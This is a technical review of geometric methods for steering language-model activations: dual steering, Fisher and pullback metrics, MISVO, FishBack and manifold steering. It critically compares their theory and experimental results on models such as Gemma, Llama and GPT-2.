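Building H from Gemma's whole vocabulary takes about 10¹² multiplications, and the algorithm needs a new H at every step. Park and colleagues reduce the work by using only the 20,000 most likely tokens and by solving for v with the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies vectors by H without building it. About 20 of these matrix-vector products are enough, so each step takes roughly a thousandth of the computation.

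Leaving out the rare tokens makes the covariance only slightly less accurate. With a single token the covariance is zero, so its distance from the full matrix, which was 0.20 at the start of steering, must be the size of the full matrix. With 20 tokens the distance was 0.012, and with 20,000 it rounded to zero.

### Experiments on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

To test the method on Gemma-3-4B, Park and colleagues built a list of counterfactual pairs. They collected tokens to which the model assigns high probability after contexts such as "I don't want to", then had the language model Claude identify each verb's base form and generate its counterparts. This gave over 300 pairs for concepts such as base form to third person, base form to "-ing" form, base form to past tense, and English to French. When two English verbs had the same French translation, such as "acheter" for "buy" and "purchase",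 they merged the pairs into one outcome.

The contexts came from 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. For each concept, one group of contexts led to base tokens and the other to target tokens. The contexts were not matched pairs that differed only in the concept, so the two groups may also differ in other ways.

For MetaCLIP-2, images took the place of tokens. One set contained COCO photographs, with concepts such as dog to cat or carrot to broccoli. The other contained generated pictures of coloured shapes, with concepts such as yellow to green. Pairs are easier to define here because "blue triangles" is an obvious counterpart to "blue circles".

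Park and colleagues computed two candidate probes from the training contexts, one as the difference between the groups' mean λ and the other as the difference between their mean φ. Both probes separated the test contexts well. The researchers then steered the test contexts along each probe with both methods until the target tokens had 99.99% of the pair mass.

At each step they measured three things, and compared the methods at equal values of the concept probability:

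- The pair mass, which should stay constant.
- The forward KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering.
- The change in the ranking of off-target outcomes. For each outcome they took the absolute change in 1/rank, and they weighted it by the outcome's original probability.

In the three-token model, additive steering moves "friend" from second place to first and the pair from first to second. Each change in 1/rank is 0.5, so the third measure is 0.5 for additive steering, compared with zero for dual steering.

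Both methods raised the concept probability to nearly 1 in the trained models. With the difference of mean φ as the probe, dual steering did better on all three measures for English to French, yellow to green and carrot to broccoli. Park and colleagues report the same pattern for other concepts and for the other probe, but almost entirely as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to give as a single number.

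The main comparison is somewhat unfair to additive steering because it uses the difference of mean φ, which is a probe rather than a step in representation space. With the difference of mean λ, additive steering did nearly as well as dual steering on KL divergence for several concepts. Park and colleagues still consider dual steering more robust because it better preserves the ranking of off-target tokens, but this advantage is much narrower than the main comparison suggests.

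The KL measure also favours dual steering by design because, by the theorem, dual steering minimises it. The pair mass and the ranking are more independent evidence. But the selection of test contexts described earlier favours additive steering. All three measures assess only the prediction of a single next token, so they don't show whether dual steering produces better text.

### When the probe is imperfect

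The theorem requires the probe score to determine the concept probability everywhere on the hyperplane. Park and colleagues found that this doesn't strictly hold in trained models. The probe was accurate on natural contexts, but steering along the dual path moved λ to points where the concept probability was usually lower than in unsteered test contexts with the same probe score.

The three-token model shows how this can happen. Suppose training produced the probe (1, −0.3) instead of (1, 0). If the second coordinate of λ hardly varies among the training contexts, the two classify them equally well. Dual steering now also lowers the second coordinate of φ, which is the probability of "friend":

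P(friend) = 0.10 − 0.3t, P(mother) = 0.01 + 1.27t

The path meets the boundary at t = 1/3, where the probability of "friend" reaches zero and the share of "mother" in the pair is only 43%. As the path approaches this point, the probe score goes to infinity and the probe's estimate of the concept probability goes to 1, but the true share never exceeds this. The regularised algorithm can raise the share further by moving along the edge between "father" and "mother", with "friend" almost eliminated. Additive steering with the same probe has no such limit, although "friend" still has a probability of 46% when the share of "mother" reaches 62.5%.

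If the probe tilts the other way, to (1, 0.3), dual steering does reach a share of 62.5%, but "friend" rises to 28%, compared with 94% under additive steering. Dual steering doesn't repair a bad probe, but the smaller rise agrees with the reply of Park and colleagues, who say that the method still preserved the off-target distribution better when the assumption failed.

### When the pairs disagree

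The second assumption is that predictions factorise. Wang and colleagues show that this holds exactly when the log-odds between target and base are the same in every pair. This condition often fails. For example, a list of third-person verbs contains both "walk"/"walks" and "eat"/"eats". After "We went for long", "walks" is much more likely than "walk" because it is also a plural noun, but "eats" has no such advantage over "eat".

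Exact optimality requires the target and base token vectors to differ by the same vector in every pair. Let d_i be the target token's vector minus the base token's vector for pair i, so that the log-odds in the pair are d_i·λ. The theorem requires (d_i − d_j)·λ = 0 for every λ on the hyperplane and for λ_0. Since λ_0 lies off the hyperplane, these points span the whole space, so d_i − d_j must be zero. The same reasoning shows that the probe must equal the common difference. Parallel differences, as in the subspace version of the linear representation hypothesis, would not be enough, because they could have different lengths.

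No trained model is likely to meet this condition exactly, and the condition is just as strict on a small patch of the hyperplane. At best, the second claim is approximately true for concepts whose pairs are very regular. Verb forms are among the more promising candidates.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that factorisation may not hold in practice. They argue that although the proof relies on it, the difference between the two methods doesn't, because that difference comes from how probability moves between pairs and neutral tokens. This is a fair defence of the comparison with additive steering, but it doesn't restore the claim that no other method with the same probe score would have smaller side effects. That claim needs testing for each concept.

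### Concepts without counterfactual tokens

Much of the interest in steering concerns behaviour such as honesty or refusal, but these concepts probably do not have counterfactual tokens. An honest answer and a dishonest one may both begin with "The" and differ only several words later. A refusal might start with "I" and a compliant answer with "Sure", but those words differ in more than refusal, and the next word has no obvious counterpart.

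One can still run dual steering with an honesty probe, because the algorithm uses only β. The theorem's first claim still holds, so dual steering changes the next-token distribution as little as possible for the chosen probe score. But without pairs, the off-target part of that change is undefined, so the second claim is meaningless.

When the pairs are known, it is simpler to move probability from "father" to "mother" directly in the model's output, which changes nothing else and requires no geometry. Dual steering is useful in practice only if the probe also generalises to unlisted pairs. Park and colleagues present dual steering as an illustration of their geometry, and it is more convincing as an illustration than as a tool for these particular concepts.

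The method is also limited by the layer it changes. In a standard transformer, λ at one position feeds only the softmax at that position. Later positions use activations from earlier layers, so changing λ can influence the rest of the text only through the next token the model picks. A vector added at an earlier layer, as in most steering, can affect everything the model computes afterwards.

Entesari and colleagues also steer the final representation, but they replace the concept and its pairs with a reward. Their method, MISVO, adds a separate vector u to λ at each position of a response. It adjusts these vectors to increase the reward, such as a preference model's score, minus a multiple of the penalty

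½ uᵀFu

summed over positions. F is the output Fisher matrix at that position, averaged over texts from the unsteered model. MISVO estimates F once and then keeps it fixed, whereas dual steering recomputes H at every step. Entesari and colleagues prove that the penalty's gradient matches the gradient of the reverse KL over the whole text for small vectors, but they give no such guarantee for large ones.

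They compared this penalty with others on 100 prompts, using LFM2.5, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The KL figures are reverse KL in nats, summed over all tokens of a response and measured on texts from the unsteered model:

| Method | Reward | KL from the original model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Penalty on Euclidean length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
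| Best of 256 unsteered responses | 8.89 | – |

The Fisher penalty gave a higher reward than no penalty, with less than a third of the KL divergence. The Euclidean penalty kept the model so close to its original behaviour that choosing the best of 256 unsteered responses gave a higher reward than steering with that penalty. Each row of the table covers a single setting, so the table doesn't show that the Fisher penalty is better at every strength. A weaker Euclidean penalty might have balanced reward and KL divergence better.

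In the larger comparison, on four models and two tasks, MISVO had or tied for the highest average reward in six of seven settings. On Gemma-3-4B its preference score was 9.56, compared with 9.27 for AISP, an earlier method that also steers the final representation, and 9.10 for choosing the best unsteered response. Both the reward and the evaluation score came from the same preference model, so part of the gain may reflect that model's quirks. The experiments support measuring a step by its effect on the output, but they don't test whether dual steering protects unrelated concepts.

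## Interventions at intermediate layers

The methods in the previous section change λ, but most steering methods add a vector much earlier in the network. To calculate that vector's effect on the prediction, one has to pull the output Fisher matrix H back through the layers between the intervention and λ. Neither H alone nor the vector's Euclidean length gives this effect.

### The pullback metric

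Let h be the residual-stream vector at the layer and position where one steers, and let λ = f(h) be the final representation that the remaining layers compute from it. A small step δh changes λ by about Jδh, where J is the Jacobian of f. Putting this into the quadratic formula for the KL divergence gives

D(P_h ‖ P_{h+δh}) ≈ ½ (Jδh)ᵀH(Jδh) = ½ δhᵀGδh, where G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback metric. It depends on the text as well as the layer, because both J and H do. Some directions have zero length under G. For example, the last normalisation discards the overall length of the stream, so lengthening the vector just before it doesn't change the prediction. Wang and colleagues point out that G is also the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, which is standard in optimisation. This is the Hessian of the model's log loss without the term for the curvature of the later layers.

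The probe has to go back through the same layers. A step δh changes the probe score β·λ by β·(Jδh) = (Jᵀβ)·δh, so the covector q = Jᵀβ does for h what β does for λ. Suppose we want to raise the score by ρ with the least change in the output. This is the earlier problem of finding the nearest representation with a given probe score, now with G as the metric and q as the probe, so the step is

δh = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

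G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, which inverts G on the directions that affect the output and maps the others to zero. The formula assumes that the directions with no effect on the output also have no effect on the probe score.

With G = I, the formula reduces to ρq/‖q‖², which is additive steering along the probe's gradient q. Methods that add a difference of class means also ignore G, but the vector they add is not q, so this special case does not describe them exactly. At the last layer, J = I and the general formula gives the direction H⁻¹β, which is the initial direction of dual steering.

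We can add a lower layer to the three-token model by setting λ₁ = h₁ + 0.5h₂ and λ₂ = h₂. For the gender probe β = (1, 0), this gives q = (1, 0.5). Starting from 89% for "father", 1% for "mother" and 10% for "friend", two steps that both raise the log-odds of "mother" against "father" by 1 compare as follows:

| Step | δh | Change in the logit of "friend" | Probability of "friend" after | KL divergence |
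| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along q | (0.80, 0.40) | 1.30 | 28.6% | 0.110 |
| Optimal | (1.44, −0.89) | 0.01 | 9.9% | 0.007 |

The optimal step is almost twice as long as the other but changes the output about a sixteenth as much.

The optimal step at the intermediate layer changes λ by (1, −0.89), as the optimal step at the last layer does. The two changes are equal at any layer where J is invertible, since JG⁻¹q = H⁻¹β. The theory therefore gives no reason to steer early if only the next token matters. Any reason has to come from effects on later tokens, which G leaves out.

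### Where the quadratic approximation ends

The quadratic formula predicts KL divergences of 0.080 and 0.0049 for the two steps in the table, nearly 30% too low in both cases. At larger strengths, the direction also stops being optimal. Raising the log-odds by 5 in a single step along the original optimal direction lowers "friend" from 10% to 4%, because H changes along the way. Recomputing G after every small step prevents this and, in this example, where the lower layer is linear, reproduces dual steering. In a real network, J also changes from point to point, which adds another source of error.

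Wang and colleagues derive a radius, ηm/(2C), within which the formula's relative error stays below η. Here m is the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions in use, and C bounds the third-order error. The radius is usually tiny because m is. The formula's direction seems to be more reliable than its predicted KL. In small synthetic models, they took steps that exceeded the radius by median factors of 82 to 1,183, and the median cosine between the formula's direction and the exact minimiser was still at least 0.997. But those steps raised the probe score by only 0.1, whereas moving a concept from 10% to 90% within its pairs requires a change in log-odds of 4.4.

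### FishBack's experiments

Wang and colleagues built a method called FishBack on this formula. It takes up to 30 steps and recomputes the direction at each one. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B by changing verbs from the base form to the third person ("run" to "runs"), the "-ing" form or the past tense. They used only contexts that met Park and colleagues' selection rule, which requires three tokens from the verb pairs to hold at least 70% of the probability.

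On GPT-2 Small they could compute G exactly. On the 8-billion-parameter models even J is too expensive, so they computed only products Gv, in three stages:

1. Estimate Jv by running the remaining layers on h plus and minus a tiny multiple of v.
2. Multiply the result by H, using only the 1,000 most likely tokens.
3. Multiply by Jᵀ through backpropagation.

They estimated the 50 leading eigenvectors of G from 140 such products and solved for the direction within the span of these eigenvectors. On these models, they kept J fixed for all 30 steps and updated only H and q.

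FishBack applies a modified version of the optimal direction. When G is very uneven, the optimal direction can be almost perpendicular to q, and reaching a target would take impractically long steps. FishBack therefore takes only the optimal direction's component perpendicular to q and mixes it with q so that the cosine between the applied direction and q is always 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models.

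They compared methods at equal values of the concept probability (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%), using only cases in which both methods reached the target. The side effect was the forward KL divergence over the tokens outside the verb pairs, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Each entry below is the median ratio of the other method's off-target KL to FishBack's:

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small, layers 3–11 | Llama-3-8B, layers 8 and 16 | Qwen3-8B, layers 6 and 18 |
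| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAA (difference of class means) | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| ActAdd (difference between two prompts) | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| ITI (directions from probes) | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| ReFT (trained intervention) | 2.67 | 2.20 | 1.93 |
| Representation Surgery (fitted affine map) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| FishBack without the metric | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five baselines in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

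FishBack had the lower median throughout, but individual cases varied a lot. On GPT-2 Small, it did better than CAA in 69% of cases, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.81 to 3.03. The last row is a demanding test because the competing method is chosen after the results are known, but FishBack still did better in about two thirds of those cases.

The five baselines use one fixed direction for all contexts, while FishBack computes a new one for each, so part of its advantage could come from this flexibility. The version without the metric has the same flexibility, since it recomputes q at every step and moves along q. Its ratios of 1.30, 1.79 and 2.45 are therefore the best estimate of what the metric contributes.

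The figure for Qwen is the least reliable of the three. It is based on 165 of 600 combinations of context and layer, because the version without the metric reached only 36% of targets at layer 6 and 23% at layer 18, compared with 75% and 68% for FishBack. Wang and colleagues suggest that this version moved too slowly along the concept. But to first order, a step along q raises the probe score more than any other step of the same length, so the shortfall must have a cause outside the linear theory.

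A more serious limitation is that the measure of side effects ignores how much probability moves to tokens outside the pair. In the three-token model it would be zero even when additive steering raises "friend" from 10% to 79%, because "friend" is the only token outside the pair and always has 100% of the rescaled distribution. Wang and colleagues argue that the measure captures most of the total off-target change because the pair tokens hold little of the probability. But their selection rule requires those tokens to hold at least 70%, so the measured part has a weight of at most 30%. The experiments therefore show that FishBack better preserves the relative probabilities of unrelated tokens, but they don't show how much probability moves to those tokens.

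Using H at the intermediate layers without J gave 1.35 to 2.72 times FishBack's off-target KL on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times on Qwen. There were too few cases on Llama to estimate the ratio. On the two larger models, the result was indistinguishable from steering along q, and on GPT-2 Small it was worse than steering along q at three of four layers. H describes steps in λ, so one shouldn't expect it to work on h.

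### What "97% non-Euclidean" measures

Wang and colleagues report that on GPT-2 Small the pullback metric deviates from a Euclidean one by more than 97% at every layer they tested. The figure is the distance from G to the nearest multiple of the identity matrix, divided by the size of G. (Both are Frobenius norms, the square root of the sum of squared entries.) They prove that it equals

√(1 − r/d), where r = (Σ gᵢ)² / Σ gᵢ²

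Here d is the number of dimensions and the gᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. The participation rank r roughly counts the directions that carry most of G's weight, and it equals k when G is a projection onto k dimensions.

With GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, any matrix with a participation rank of 45 or less deviates by more than 97%. A model with three possible tokens and 768-dimensional vectors would deviate by at least 99.9%, because its G has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. It would still deviate by that much if those eigenvalues were equal and q lay in the plane of their eigenvectors, even though a step along q would then be optimal. The 97% deviation means that the next token depends on few directions, which is unsurprising in contexts where three tokens hold most of the probability. It doesn't measure curvature or the harm done by Euclidean steering.

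For that harm, the relation between q and the eigenvectors of G matters. A step along q changes the output more than the optimal step by the factor

(qᵀGq)(qᵀG⁻¹q) / (qᵀq)²

If G has eigenvalues 100 and 1 and q lies halfway between the two eigenvectors, the factor is 25.5. If q lies along either eigenvector, the factor is 1 and the metric makes no difference. The factor is at most (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. A large κ therefore allows a large gain but doesn't predict one. On GPT-2 Small, κ was around 50 to 95 million, so the limit exceeds 12 million, but the measured advantage of using the metric had a median of 1.30.

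The same theory explains why crude steering vectors often work acceptably. A step's objective value exceeds the optimal step's by half the squared length, measured with G, of the difference between the two steps. If that difference lies in directions that hardly affect the output, the excess is almost zero. A vector can therefore have a low cosine with the optimal direction and still work acceptably.

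### How the gain varies with depth

For each layer, Wang and colleagues tested up to 18 combinations of concept and competing method. On GPT-2 Small, FishBack's advantage became more consistent with depth, from 10 significant results out of 16 at layer 3 to 18 out of 18 at layer 11. On the larger models, the advantage nearly disappeared about three quarters of the way through the layers. On Llama, 15 of 17 results were significant at layer 8 and 10 of 18 at layer 16, but only 1 of 18 at layer 24. On Qwen, 15 of 18 were significant at layer 6 and all 18 at layer 18, but only 2 of 18 at layer 27.

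They attribute the loss of this advantage to a more even metric at the deepest layers, which leaves less to correct. On Qwen, the metric's condition number did fall about fortyfold between layers 6 and 27. On Llama, however, it fell from 12,000 to 4,000 between layers 8 and 16 and then barely changed up to layer 24, where the advantage vanished. They also cite the remaining gains at the deepest layers, which tended to be larger when q had a larger component along directions in which the metric is large, with rank correlations of 0.50 on Llama and 0.62 on Qwen. At layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, the same correlation was negative (−0.41), and they do not explain why.

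FishBack's fixed mixing ratio may also have contributed. Let s be the size of its perpendicular component relative to the optimal one, for the same change in probe score. To second order, the output change exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to (s − 1)². A step along q alone has s = 0, so FishBack loses its advantage at s = 2 and does worse beyond that. The median cosines between q and the solved direction imply the following values:

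| Model | s from the earliest to the deepest layer |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.4, 0.6, 1.1, 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.7, 2.0, 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6, 2.0, 3.1 |

The mixing ratio alone would thus explain why the gain disappears at the deepest layers of the larger models and persists throughout GPT-2 Small. But it can't be the whole explanation, because it would also leave almost no gain at the middle layers of Llama and Qwen, where many or all of the results were significant. The calculation also ignores the regulariser in FishBack's solution.

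Without using a fixed mixing ratio, Picozzi found that the advantage over a step along q in the 24-layer Pythia-410M was largest at early to middle layers and shrank towards the output. Most practitioners steer in the early and middle layers, where both studies found a gain. How fast the gain shrinks in later layers seems to depend on the model and the method.

### Where the much larger figures come from

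Picozzi, in a single-author preprint, reports up to two orders of magnitude less off-target change than Euclidean methods. Most of the steering experiments compute q, the gradient at an intermediate layer of an objective such as the log-odds of a true answer against a false one. They compare a step along q with a step along (G + αI)⁻¹q, where α is typically 1% of G's largest eigenvalue. The second direction doesn't depend on the activation coordinates if the regulariser changes with them.

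The most convincing result is Picozzi's advance prediction, using only G and q, of how much more the step along q would change the output for the same change in the objective. Across 3,515 measurements on 11 models, the measured ratio was typically 0.967 times the predicted one. This test is more useful than the earlier test of the quadratic formula itself because it concerns the advantage of one method over another. The prediction became less accurate for larger interventions, with the measured advantage averaging 92%, 86% and 76% of the predicted one at three increasing sizes.

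The advantage itself varied widely between experiments:

| Experiment | Off-target change of the Euclidean method relative to the Fisher method |
| --- | --- |
| Writing style, instruction-tuned models | 4–550 times |
| True against false capital cities, instruction-tuned models | 30–190 times |
| Reducing sycophancy, instruction-tuned models | 8–74 times |
| Factual steering, six Pythia models | up to 73 times |
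| Editing single facts, GPT-2 | 10.6 times on average |
| One update reused across prompts, four models | 2.9–6.3 times |

The phrase "up to two orders of magnitude" describes the top of these ranges. In the first three rows, the methods had the same effect on average over 12 prompts, but not on each prompt. For the Pythia models, the figures compare the methods at the change they aimed for, which may differ from the change they achieved.

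The measured advantage also depends on the baseline. In fine-tuning with low-rank adapters, a Fisher-based update caused 60 to 250 times less off-target change than the optimiser Adam. The advantage was a factor of 1.57 over a tuned version of Adam with an explicit KL penalty, in a test on a smaller model. The Euclidean baseline in the steering experiments is usually a gradient step, so the large ratios don't show how the method would compare with steering along a difference of class means.

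FishBack's gain from the metric was only 1.3 to 2.5, so the two studies appear to disagree. But they made changes of very different sizes. One of Picozzi's experiments recomputed both directions after every step and found ratios of 11 to 127 for changes in log-odds of 0.05 to 0.4. A change of 0.4 takes a probability from 50% to 60%. That experiment also summed the KL divergences between successive predictions, so it measured the path and not only its end. FishBack pushed concepts as far as 90%, mixed q back into its direction and counted only changes among unrelated tokens. Any of these differences could reduce the ratio.

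Both methods normally need a new calculation for each prompt, so they are much less convenient than adding a stored vector. Picozzi also tested a reusable update, learned from four "donor" prompts per objective. Its metric was the average of G over four reference prompts whose predictions should stay the same. The update was applied unchanged to eight new prompts and moved the average log-odds in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of model, objective and strength. When updates were matched for their effect on the donor prompts, this one changed the predictions along the reference texts 2.9 to 6.3 times less than the Euclidean update, and at least 2 times less than an update that used the donor prompts' own metric.

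This test is closer to practical steering, though its reference texts were continuations of the same four prompts that supplied the metric. It therefore shows that one can protect chosen prompts, but not whether the protection extends to others. The changes in the log-odds of the donor prompts were again small, at 0.05 to 0.2.

### From the next token to whole texts

MISVO, the reward-driven method from the previous section, adds a vector u_t to λ at position t. Its penalty stands in for the reverse KL divergence over a whole text. Entesari and colleagues show that the exact gradient of this divergence with respect to u_t has two parts.

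One part is F_t(u_t)u_t, where F_t is the output Fisher matrix at position t under the steered prediction, averaged over texts from the steered model. This part describes the direct effect on token t. The other part describes how a change in token t alters the rest of the text. Estimating it requires sampling whole texts, and the estimates are noisy.

MISVO leaves out the second part and replaces F_t(u_t) with its fixed average over unsteered texts. Entesari and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the gradient is at most

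3B³‖u_t‖² + √V B³‖u_t‖ Σ_{τ<t} ‖u_τ‖ + B³ Σ_{τ>t} ‖u_τ‖²

V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and B is the largest singular value of the matrix of token vectors. The first term comes from evaluating F_t without steering, the second from using unsteered texts, and the third from ignoring the rest of the text. Every term is quadratic in the steering vectors, while the gradient of the penalty is linear in them, so the error becomes negligible relative to the gradient as steering becomes weak. The third term is quadratic because the later divergences are quadratic in the vectors that cause them.

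The bound guarantees little at realistic strengths. It grows with the length of the text, and √V is 512 for Gemma's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. In the LFM2.5 experiment described earlier, the vectors for a whole response had a combined length of about 340 and caused a total KL of 47.5 nats. The evidence for the penalty at that strength comes from the empirical results rather than the theorem.

Those results are favourable but limited. The competing method AISP reached a slightly lower reward than MISVO in that experiment (9.28 against 9.60), with over six times the KL. Surprisingly, a penalty based directly on KL did worse than the Fisher approximation on both measures, with a reward of 8.49 and a KL of 120. Entesari and colleagues don't identify the cause, and because they report only one setting per method, poor tuning could be the cause. They also measured KL along texts from the unsteered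 model, so the figures don't reflect how steering changes which texts the model writes.

In the larger comparison, AISP had the higher preference score on Llama-3-8B, 11.07 against 10.80. On programming problems, where the reward was the share of unit tests passed, MISVO reached 73.9% on LFM2.5 and 76.1% on Gemma-3-4B, compared with 70.3% and 73.9% for the best of an equal number of unsteered responses. On Llama-3-8B, both reached 73.3%. Unit tests are harder to exploit than a preference model, but the search for a good response used the same tests as the evaluation. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates 256 responses per prompt on the smaller models and 1,024 on the larger ones.

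The theorem doesn't carry over directly to intermediate layers, because a vector added there also changes the activations that later positions read through attention. For such a vector, the metric for a whole text is

G_text = Σ_t E[J_tᵀH_tJ_t]

where J_t is the Jacobian from the steered activation to λ at position t, H_t is the output Fisher matrix there, and the average is over unsteered texts. The ordinary G is only the first term of this sum. A direction can therefore cost nothing under G and still alter everything after the next token.

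FishBack uses only that first term, and its tests cover a single prediction. Picozzi's reusable updates also used the metric at the end of each prompt, but were evaluated by the KL divergence over a whole continuation. The 2.9-fold to 6.3-fold reduction in that divergence is therefore some evidence that a next-token metric also limits unintended changes to later predictions, at least when steering is weak and the continuation is fixed in advance.

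Even an accurate measurement of next-token KL can miss a change that matters. Suppose steering raises the probability of an unwanted token from 0.01% to 1% at every position and scales the other tokens down equally. The forward KL is only 0.009 nats per token, and the quadratic formula, which gives little weight to rare tokens, predicts about a ninth of that. In a 500-token response, the chance that the unwanted token appears at least once rises from 5% to 99%.

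A small KL also doesn't guarantee that the steered activation resembles those the model produces without steering. G measures only the effect on the output, so using it can lead to a long step along directions that barely affect the next token, ending in regions that no ordinary text reaches. Some methods fit a surface to recorded activations to avoid such regions.

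## Curved sets of activations

A model's activations for a given set of texts may lie on or near a curved line or surface, which researchers call an activation manifold. A straight step can then end at a vector that no text produces. This curvature describes where the activations lie, whereas the output Fisher matrix describes how predictions change around any point, including points that never occur.

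### A circle in a flat plane

Suppose the final representations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 5, evenly spaced and in order. Each day's token vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as that day's representation. At Monday's point, the model gives "Monday" a probability of 76% and "Sunday" and "Tuesday" 12% each.

A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the circle, and its midpoint is only 1.1 from the centre. The middle of the arc, between Tuesday and Wednesday, gives a much sharper prediction:

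| Halfway from Monday to Thursday | Tuesday, Wednesday | Monday, Thursday | Other three days together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along the arc | 48% each | 1.6% each | under 0.1% |
| Straight in λ | 29% each | 14% each | 14% |
| Straight in φ | 20% each | 15% each | 30% |

The plane in this example is flat, with Euclidean distances, and only the set of points is curved. An invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't straighten the set, because it turns the circle into an ellipse and keeps straight lines straight. We can therefore determine whether a straight step leaves the set without choosing a metric.

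The texts and the earlier layers determine the shape of the set. The softmax assigns a prediction to every point of the plane, whether or not that point occurs, so the same output layer is compatible with a circle, a straight line or a scattered cloud. The last row of the table shows that a straight path in φ also leaves the circle, so dual steering doesn't prevent this problem.

A fixed vector also cannot move every day on the circle three days forward. The vector from Monday to Thursday does this for Monday. Adding it to Wednesday should give Saturday, but it gives a point at 2.5 times the circle's radius from its centre, in nearly the direction of Thursday.

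### Steering the mean of a normal distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a task in which the correct prediction is a known distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for each number. After about 100 numbers, its probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation held at 100, the activations formed a smooth, bent curve.

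Sarfati and colleagues then tried to move last-layer activations from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The linear method added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and for 300. The other method followed a spline, a smooth curve through the average activations at the means in between. The spline kept the predictions close to the intended standard deviation. Under linear steering, the predictions had a much larger variance by the time their mean reached 500. The paper plots this increase but doesn't give a number for it.

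The bend in this curve is less inevitable than the bend in the circle of weekdays. Halfway along a straight line in λ, each token's logit is the average of its values at the two ends. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of the number n is

−(n − μ)² / 2σ² + constant

The average of this expression for μ = 300 and μ = 700 is the expression for μ = 500, apart from the constant. If the model's predictions were exactly normal with equal variance, they would lie on a straight line in λ, and linear steering would work perfectly. The last normalisation, which comes after the steered activations, only rescales the logits. Because the midpoint of two vectors is never longer than their average length, this rescaling would, if anything, make the prediction narrower.

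The extra variance therefore probably comes from small departures from the normal curve. Suppose each prediction is 98% normal and spreads the other 2% evenly over all 1,000 numbers. The 2% hardly matters at either end, where the standard deviation is about 110, but it produces a large error at the midpoint in λ, where the standard deviation is about 210. This happens because averaging logarithms gives great weight to the tails, where the evenly spread 2% is far larger than the normal probability.

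The model can also make wide predictions without steering. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 in the middle of a list. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the variance jumped and took about 300 tokens to return to its old value. Linear steering moved the activations off the curve for a standard deviation of 100, which is a failure if the aim is to change only the mean. But this doesn't show that the activations left the whole range the model produces without steering.

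The same task shows that linear probes can easily read a concept even when its activations lie on a curve. Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier with one probe vector for each mean, and its test accuracy rose from 87% at the first layer to 99% at the last. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 worked only for nearby means. Steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 again moved the predictions away from the intended family. Steering along a smooth sequence of probe vectors kept the standard deviation steady, but only between means of 300 and 500.

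### Curves in the activations and in the outputs

If bent curves of activations matter for behaviour, one would expect the outputs to follow corresponding curves. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They fitted an activation manifold for each task in three steps:

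1. Record the activations at layer 28, at the last token of each question, and keep the 64 directions along which they vary most.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point per answer.
3. Fit a spline through these points, and close it into a loop for weekdays and months.

They fitted a behaviour manifold in a similar way, using the output probabilities of the possible answers and one class for everything else. They first took the square root of each probability, which places the distributions on a sphere, as in the Fisher–Rao geometry.

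Distances along the two manifolds had correlations of 0.89 to 0.999 across the four tasks. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly with distances along the behaviour manifold, at 0.36 to 0.89.

For the first intervention, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between each pair of answers, either on a straight line or on the spline. Along the spline, probability moved through the intermediate answers in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens together gained more probability than any single answer. The researchers measured how far the outputs strayed from the behaviour manifold over the whole path.

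The second intervention ran in the opposite direction. It started with a path along the behaviour manifold and used an optimiser to find activations that produced those outputs. The researchers then measured how closely these activations followed the activation spline, using R², which is 1 for a perfect match:

| Task | Output distance, straight line | Output distance, spline | R², straight line | R², optimised path |
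| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Straight paths strayed 2.6 to 3.0 times as far from natural outputs as the splines did. This comparison favors the spline, because it passes through the average activations for all the answers in between, while the straight line uses only the two endpoints. Comparing the spline with a chain of straight segments through the same averages would show how much the smooth curve contributes.

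The reverse test is stronger evidence because its target is a path of outputs rather than activations. It isn't wholly independent, though, because the optimiser searched only 32 of the 64 directions that the researchers had chosen from natural activations. The match for ages is also much weaker than the others.

Both paths in the first test have the same endpoints, so the result concerns the answers in between. Whether those intermediate answers are desirable depends on the goal. By the standard applied to "father" and "mother", passing through Tuesday and Wednesday on the way from Monday to Thursday is a side effect, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues count it as the natural route. Their standard suits gradually raising a model's estimate of an age much better than it suits replacing one weekday with another.

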